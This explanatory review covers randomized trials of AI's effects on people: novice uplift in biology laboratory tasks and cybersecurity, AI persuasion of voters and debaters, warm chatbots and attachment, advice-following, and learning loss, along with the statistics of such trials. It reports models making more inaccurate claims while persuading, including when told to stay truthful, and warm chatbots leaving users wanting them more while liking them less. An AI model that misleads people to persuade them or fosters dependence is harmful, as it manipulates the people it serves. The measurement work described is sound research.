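Zhang and colleagues published their study on 26 February 2026, eight days after Hong and colleagues published theirs. Zhang's study appeared to show that AI turns novices into near-experts, while Hong's appeared to show that it made no significant difference. The choice of models can't explain much of this disagreement, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

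Part of the contrast comes from the units. If 5% of unaided answers are right, the odds ratio interval of 2.63 to 6.87 means that novices with AI were right roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times as often. The pooled laboratory interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is already a ratio of success rates, and it just overlaps that range. Both central estimates are above 1. The results therefore differ more in the size of the benefit than in its direction, although the studies measured such different things that one number shouldn't be expected to fit both.

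The written study measured participants' answers, so a participant could submit a correct answer supplied by a model. Participants in the laboratory study still had to carry out a correct answer by hand, with no experience of the work and without knowing what a healthy result looks like. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach such skills better than text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

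Videos therefore gave the control group much of the help it needed. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. In the written study, novices with only the internet answered correctly about 5% of the time, which left far more room for improvement.

One of Zhang's task sets supports this explanation. AI provided no advantage on a long virology problem when the researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, a difference well within chance. The evidence is flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

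The participants' skill at getting good answers from a model, which researchers call elicitation, mattered in both studies. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Some of Zhang's participants had experience in testing language models, which may have helped, but they also did worse than the models alone. Better elicitation would probably raise both results. But in the laboratory study, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so using them more in the same way might not have helped much.

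The models also made mistakes in the laboratory study, often giving wrong sequences and recommending unsuitable materials in the DNA assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the internet group's. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

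### Description instead of hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues studied a similar question in a pilot at Los Alamos with ten people. Three of the five participants with ChatGPT completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four successful people in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed the task, and a laboratory test confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

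From this experience, the researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no test to be informative. They would rather record what happens at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes. They also argue that these studies don't currently inform decisions that need one clear answer, and that knowing how AI helps can suggest where to intervene. In early sessions, for example, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from a version of ChatGPT to press a red button on equipment that had none. If novices depend on a model to operate equipment, a developer could have the model refuse to give operating instructions.

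They suggest choosing the size of the AI group according to how persistent an attacker would be. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one is only $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

Detailed observation is useful, and it is most of what a study with ten participants can offer, but it can't replace a comparison between groups. Observers who watched only the AI group might have blamed the invented red button for delays that people without AI also experienced, for other reasons. Hong and colleagues did both, and their most informative results come from recording each step in two randomized groups. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs at least a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

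Romero-Severson and colleagues propose combining trials with benchmarks. A few large trials would show where AI helps people, and researchers would then build benchmarks around those points and repeat them on every new model.

### Students, novices and a single route to harm

Critics of these trials point out that students differ from terrorists. A determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might try harder to get useful answers from a model, but would probably also get further without AI, so greater motivation could either widen or narrow the gap between the groups. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues left out these steps, so their success rates don't show how many novices could make a weapon.

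The laboratory trial also tested only one set of skills. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, acknowledges in an article for METR (2026) that it directly addresses only one threat, but he thinks it is informative about others because models' benchmark scores tend to be correlated across fields. Gupta and colleagues, however, used the same model and design in four domains and found material uplift in only one, so the benefits to people may differ across fields even when benchmark scores are correlated.

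A more serious objection is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, so a model might help them cause harm well before it helps a beginner. Past attackers have often had training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they could learn too late that a model is dangerous in the hands of experts.

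The best reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass casualties. Ten million people with some scientific education would include an average of ten such people, and 10,000 specialists would include an average of 0.01. For both groups to be equally dangerous, a willing specialist would have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice. That is possible if novices almost never succeed, so we can't tell from the size of the groups alone which is more dangerous.

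The limited evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists' estimated gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', though chance could explain the difference. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 participants. On planning tasks, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans were not fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested experts in a laboratory. Righetti says that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

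Hong and colleagues switched off the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. This would exaggerate the benefit for an ordinary user of the public version, but it is the right way to judge what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed. It also makes the lack of a clear effect more reassuring, because refusals can't explain it. Participants in RAND's exercise used public models and had trouble with refusals, so that result is weaker evidence of what the models could do.

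Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of having difficulty with them. The large benefit in the study shows that safeguards didn't stop novices from getting useful help with these tasks. But the lack of reported difficulty doesn't prove that a safeguard was absent or easy to evade, and many of the questions were probably innocuous enough for a model to answer anyway.

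The laboratory trial could also understate what AI can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because specialized biology models make fewer errors and people are becoming more skilled at using AI. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites this trial, which used mid-2025 models, as evidence on laboratory tasks. Repeating it would be a large project, since the original cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

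### Cybersecurity

There appears to be no published randomized trial of whether AI helps novices attack computer systems, although some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed had worked on cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) followed one computer science student who was new to attacking systems and used AI to learn from practice challenges. It also surveyed 29 people who had attempted the same national competition. The study can describe how a beginner uses AI, but it can't measure uplift because it followed only one student and had no control group.

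*Helpful or Harmful* (2026) describes the design of an experiment on cyber defense, in which participants repair security flaws in code from real projects. As in METR's trials, each participant works under both conditions, repairing two pieces of code with an AI assistant and two without. They have up to 30 minutes for each piece and can use the web throughout. They must find the flaw themselves, which is closer to real work than being told where it is.

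The lack of attack trials may have a practical reason. A computer attack is entirely digital, so researchers can let a model attempt one by itself in a test network, while in biology someone still has to do the physical work. If a model can complete an attack alone, a trial with novices might understate the danger, because novices can do worse than the model they are using, as Zhang's participants often did. Researchers would learn more from human trials of attacks that a model can't finish alone, where the outcome depends on whether a person can supply the missing part.

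## Persuasion experiments

An argument is persuasive if it changes people's minds, so researchers can only measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after they hear the argument. Human participants are therefore hard to avoid, but the trials are quick because a session takes minutes and almost any adult can take part.

### How researchers compute an effect

In the standard design, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a model that argues for the statement or to do a control task, such as chatting about something unrelated. They then rate the statement again, and in some studies they rate it once more weeks or months later.

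Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. After the conversations the AI group averages 52 and the control group 42. The effect is

$$52 - 42 = 10 \text{ percentage points},$$

and not the 12 points by which the AI group moved, because the control group moved by 2 without hearing any arguments.

Most researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, much as METR adjusted for developers' forecasts. This removes the variation in second ratings that first ratings predict. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard error shrinks to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ of its unadjusted size. Without the adjustment, the same precision would take about 2.8 times as many people.

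These percentage points are points on the rating scale, not a share of people. An effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

### Debates and conspiracy theories

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 US adults took part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic, a side, and either GPT-4 or another participant as an opponent. In half of the debates, the opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation.

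Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (95% interval 26.0 to 160.7%) when the opponent was GPT-4 with these details than when it was a human without them. For GPT-4 without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, and the interval included zero. The paper also states the main result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same odds ratio converted to a probability ($1.812/2.812 \approx 64.4\%$), and it excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

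Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them (p = 0.04). They later found a calculation error and corrected the value to p = 0.07 in an *Author Correction* (2026). The trial still shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat ordinary people in a timed debate, but it no longer shows that the details were the reason.

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against their theory. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the researchers found that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted in Nieman Lab).

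A 20% reduction in belief could be a fall from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which would leave a person still inclined to believe the conspiracy theory. The psychologist Robbie Sutton raised this objection in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, noting that most participants still believed the theory after the conversation. He thinks the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain.

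### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest persuasion trials compared models with each other. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, the information it had about the participant, and its post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points.

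| Factor | Comparison | Change in effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much training compute | +1.59 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | Picking the best of several draft replies | +2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | Picking the best of several draft replies | +0.63 |
| Instructions | Facts and evidence against "be as persuasive as possible" | +2.29 |
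| Personalization | Information about the participant against none | +0.43 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave all models the same post-training. Among commercial models, which differ in post-training, they found no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. A company that used size to guess which of its models was most persuasive could easily have been wrong.

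Personalization had the smallest effect in the table. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) likewise found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. An effect of 0.43 points is far too small for a trial with a few hundred people to detect, so these results are compatible with Salvi's corrected result. Tailoring a message to age or party also differs from answering each person's own theory, as GPT-4 Turbo did with conspiracy believers.

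Sample size may also explain why studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger UK trials, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

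The more persuasive conditions were usually less accurate. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. But when instructed to argue with facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

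### Candidates in real elections

Most people have firmer views on presidential candidates than on housing policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could still change people's views of candidates, in experiments tied to several campaigns, including the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal election (co-author Rand, 2025, *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*). In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

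*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the typical shift at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained after a month. Rand told Scientific American that this was not a huge effect but "substantially bigger" than he would expect from campaign ads. However, this comparison is per exposure, and ads also reach people who would never spend six minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

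The effect was much larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, a less partisan issue. PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. The models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, although the researchers had told them to stay truthful.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

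A shift of several points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several commercial models with four groups of people. One group was the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 online workers. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and had eight paid hours to prepare. The top four persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000, except in the group of random online workers.

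| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person.

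The researchers then tried to close the gap by training the debaters. Forty-three returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still had a 4.1-point advantage.

Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly worked better. Human debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the gap between them and the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed length and speed together, so the trial can't show which mattered more.

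The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is more reliable than the headline ratio of more than three to one, because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

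Canvassers usually talk to people, but these had to type. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. The result therefore shows that AI is better in a text chat with a stranger, but it is little evidence about conversations on a doorstep.

### Thousands of participants in weeks

Most of these studies recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. The 2025 UK trials ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025 with 77,000 participants, an average of about 480 a day, including any gaps between the three experiments. The laboratory trial of novices in biology took eight weeks with 153 people. The UK researchers released their results in July 2025, two months after the last conversation.

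Trials are slower when they need human persuaders. The 2026 experiments ran for seven months, even though they had fewer than 7,000 people to persuade. The selection tournament took three weeks, the debaters had three weeks' notice, and a persuader had to be online whenever a participant arrived. Researchers can therefore test a new model against an older one quickly, but they need longer to show that it beats experts.

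The speed of these trials depends on paying participants for their attention. In the 2026 trials they earned about £12 an hour, and the median conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. In the 2025 trials, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but averaged seven, so payment isn't the only reason people stay. However, they had already chosen to take part in a study. Those in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes.

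None of these trials recorded how anyone voted. Donating part of a £1 bonus is a real decision, but the stakes are very low. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were sometimes uncorrelated, so a shift of several points on a scale can't be converted into votes.

Long follow-ups are rare, and their results vary. In the 2025 UK trials, 36 to 42% of the initial effect remained after a month among participants who had talked with GPT-4o. The follow-up to the 2026 trials took place in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first.

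The remaining 1.9 points make it less likely that participants merely gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But if a campaign talked to voters in spring, little of the effect would remain by autumn unless repeated conversations sustained it, and a single-session trial can't test whether they would.

### Automatic scores

An automatic score would be faster still, and the 2025 trials tested one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased the change in participants' opinions by 2.32 points, so the score had some ability to predict which replies would be more persuasive.

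With commercial models, the same method did not increase persuasion in one experiment and increased it by 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts are too similar for selecting among them by score to help much. Building the scoring system also took tens of thousands of human conversations, and nobody knows how well it would predict people's reactions to later models.

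A simpler measure is the number of checkable claims a persuader makes, which a language model can count. In the 2026 trials, this number explained 89% of the variation in average effect across 13 groups of conversations, including those with human persuaders. In the 2025 trials, it explained 44% of the variation across all conditions.

The coached debaters' results are consistent with this, even though they made 54% more claims and hardly became more persuasive. They had started from so few claims that the increase was only 1.6 per conversation. At the 0.30 points per claim estimated in the 2025 trials, the expected gain is about 0.5 points, well within the interval of −0.5 to 2.5.

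The count could help researchers decide which new models to test on people first. It would be a poor training target, since a model could raise it by listing trivial facts. It also gives true and false claims equal weight, though a count of only the accurate claims predicted the effects less well (75%).

Developers could also ask a language model to judge how persuasive a message is, without training it on people's reactions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can come to think better of a message without changing their attitude to the policy. Even a model that predicted people's ratings of messages perfectly could therefore choose a less persuasive one.

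## Trials that last for weeks

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may tire of it, come to depend on it, get better at using it, or lose a skill they now use it for. Most persuasion trials hold a single session, which can't show how these changes develop. Some researchers contact participants again weeks after a single session to see how long an effect lasts. Others ask participants to come back every day, which also shows whether effects build up or wear off. Two large trials of daily use ran for four weeks.

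### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested how people respond to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They changed the model's warmth by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim emotions and take an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths of the pattern.

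In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. Ratings of the warm versions then fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. By the twentieth session the advantage was

$$11 - 19 \times (0.17 + 0.19) \approx 4 \text{ points}.$$

A one-session trial would have found an advantage for the warm versions nearly three times as large as the final one. Novelty wearing off explains only about half of the change, because people also came to like the cold versions more. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the advantage would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but it could have levelled off first. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations, where a warm manner looks best.

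Attachment changed in the other direction. Over the month, participants with warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness increased whichever version participants used, and slightly faster with warmer ones. Much of the increase came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The evidence for this effect is modest (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). The pattern is based on questionnaire answers, so it isn't a diagnosis of dependence. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations rules out all but a very small average effect over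 four weeks.

### Loneliness and time spent with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of the participant's own choice.

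The differences between the assigned groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those assigned text. The coefficients were −0.04 and −0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale, and participants' initial scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. The voice groups also became less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those allowed to choose their own topics.

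The more alarming results are correlations. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. But they chose how much time to spend, so someone whose month went badly for other reasons may have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't correct for what happened during the month.

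Time spent also complicates the comparison of voice and text. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day was unusually keen for a text user but about average for a user of the expressive voice, so comparing people who spent equal time undoes some of the balance that randomization created.

Fang and colleagues report that the advantages of voice diminished at high usage. This finding compares heavy users with light ones, so it doesn't mean that the advantages faded over the four weeks. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could be responsible. They also first measured dependence after a week of use. If one version made people attached within days, adjusting for that measurement would hide part of its effect.

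### Following advice and changing trust

The AI Security Institute also tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

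In the control group, 59.5% did too, which makes the first figure less striking. The researchers also had to rely on participants' own reports of what they had done. Still, more than 60% reported following advice even on matters that were consequential or hard to reverse.

Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than the control group, which had talked about hobbies (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. The two results together suggest that talking about hobbies cheers people up for a while, whereas the first result alone would have suggested that advice makes people feel worse.

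Measuring trust takes repeated sessions because trust depends on how earlier advice turned out. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some got a version with summaries of their earlier conversations, others got a version with information from a questionnaire, and a control group got neither. A one-day trial could not have tested the version with summaries, because there were no earlier conversations to summarize on the first day.

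How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on which version they had. All participants had the same number of sessions, so the evidence for the effect of repeated use is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized one. In the eight-week laboratory trial with biology novices, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, so trust doesn't always grow over time.

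The best evidence on learning to use a tool is still METR's first trial, where developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, though the trial did not randomize how much they practiced. Learning can also make the results of a long trial harder to interpret. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an exploratory trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked messages drafted by a model. Tutors who learned from the drafts may also have taught better in sessions without the model, which would make the model look less useful than it was.

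### Practising with AI and taking the exam without it

Students can do better work with AI and still learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave nearly 1,000 high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. The trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and consisted of four 90-minute sessions, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help.

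Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only textbooks and notes, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam.

Most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. They may have learned less because they skipped the thinking, because they copied wrong solutions, or both. The tutor version had both the correct solutions and instructions to give hints, so the trial can't separate the two causes. A 2026 model would rarely get such problems wrong, but students could still skip the thinking. Students in the trial who had the ordinary chatbot believed they had learned as much as everyone else.

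*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar effect in an Anthropic experiment with 52 programmers. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library they had never used, and a randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

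The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This may be because the median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Seven participants who asked the AI only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who want to understand a library may both ask better questions and learn more.

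Shen and Tamkin say that skills ideally form over months to years, but their experiment quizzed participants after an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up in a real job. Keeping a control group away from AI for months or years would also be difficult. In the first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the control group used AI against the rules. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

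AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on tests taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They had also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. That could explain why their results differed from those of the mathematics students, for whom the chatbot replaced the activity the exam tested. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Unless the researchers also assigned how students used AI, that difference could be due to which students chose each use.

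There is little evidence from longer studies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates, in which those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. This is a correlation, which could arise because struggling students rely more on AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant relationship between the length of a study and the effect on learning it measured, though short and long studies also differ in other ways.

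*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) concludes that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skills across a population, because usage records don't measure what people can do without AI. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their skills, while experimentally varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

### People who leave before the end

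The longer a trial runs, the more people drop out, and this can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a companionship chatbot does nothing for loneliness. The chatbot group and the control group each have 100 people, half with a loneliness score of 2 and half with a score of 3, so both groups average 2.5. Then 20 of the lonelier people in the chatbot group get bored and leave. The average among those who stay is

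$$\frac{50 \times 2 + 30 \times 3}{80} = 2.375,$$

and the chatbot seems to have reduced loneliness by 0.125 points.

Equal dropout in both groups doesn't solve the problem. If 20 of the less lonely people leave the control group because they have other things to do, its average rises to 2.625. The false effect doubles to 0.25 points, even though each group has lost 20%.

In Luettgau's trial, about 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, with no sign that the rate differed between groups. In Kirk's trial, 89% finished. If 11% of each group were missing, dropout could hardly explain the 6-point difference in sadness. The missing people from the warm groups would have had to score about $6/0.11 \approx 55$ points below those who stayed, and the average score was no more than about 50. Dropout could more easily explain smaller effects. In the same trial, people assigned to emotional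 conversations ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to political ones, which could be due to missing participants who differed by about half a standard deviation.

Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session. Their 992 participants had 4,960 conversations, five each, so the results describe only people who completed all five days. If one version of the chatbot caused more people to drop out than another, the comparison between versions would be biased.

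### Whether an early measurement would have been enough

For some outcomes in Kirk's trial, the first week gave much the same result as the full trial. People with warm versions saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points, a difference that was already there after the first week and didn't clearly change. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between warm and cold versions at any stage. Other effects looked quite different by the end.

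| Comparison | Trial | First measurement | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot: how engaging | Kirk and colleagues | +11 points (first session) | +4 points (session 20) |
| Emotional or political topics: reliance on the chatbot | Kirk and colleagues | +7 points (week 1) | +10 points (week 4) |
| Emotional or political topics: comfort with sharing personal information | Kirk and colleagues | +4 points (week 1) | +9 points (week 4) |
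| Advice or hobbies: well-being | Luettgau and colleagues | −0.09 (right after) | −0.02 (2 to 3 weeks) |
| Ordinary chatbot or textbooks: mathematics score | Bastani and colleagues | +48% (practice, with AI) | −17% (exam, without AI) |

Researchers could use the first measurement in place of the last only if they knew how early effects relate to later ones, and if that relationship held for the chatbot they are testing as well as the older ones they learned it from. No single rule fits all the effects in the table, because some shrink, some grow and some change sign. A rule might work for a narrow class of outcomes, such as ratings of how engaging a chatbot is, but establishing it would take several long trials with different models.

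An early measurement can stand in for a later one (what statisticians call a surrogate) only if it captures how the AI changes the final outcome. An early score can predict a later one without doing this. In Fang's trial, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end very well, with a coefficient of 0.88. But participants gave those first answers before they used the chatbot, so the answers contain no information about its effect.

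The mathematics trial shows why the choice of early measure matters. Practice scores reflected the chatbot's help but not the learning that students missed, and waiting longer would not have fixed that. An exam without AI revealed the problem within the same 90-minute session. The trial does not show whether those students were still behind at the end of the school year, because it measured only short-term outcomes.

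## Sample size and statistical power

Many of the trials described so far produced intervals that include both no effect and a large one. Researchers can estimate the risk of such an inconclusive result before they start by calculating statistical power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. As *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) explains, power increases with the number of participants, the size of the effect and the rate of false alarms that researchers accept. It decreases when outcomes vary more between people.

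### How many novices the laboratory trial needed

The eight-week biology trial is a useful example because Hong and colleagues published both their plan and the reasons it fell short. The main outcome was whether a novice completed all three core tasks. If the true success rates are $p_0$ with the internet alone and $p_1$ with AI, and each group has $n$ people, the standard error of the difference is

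$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

The researchers planned a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires the observed difference to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that threshold 90% of the time, the true difference has to be another 1.282 standard errors above it, or 2.93 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.93^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

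Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, based on pilot simulations. For those rates, the formula gives about 73 people per group. A slightly more careful version, which calculates the threshold as if both groups had the same success rate, gives the 75 they planned for. The final groups had 76 and 77 people.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. Doubling the odds would raise the rate to 12.3%, and detecting that difference would take 437 people per group.

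| Scenario | Internet only | With AI | Needed per group for 90% power | Power with 76 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 73 | 91% |
| Experts' forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 116 | 77% |
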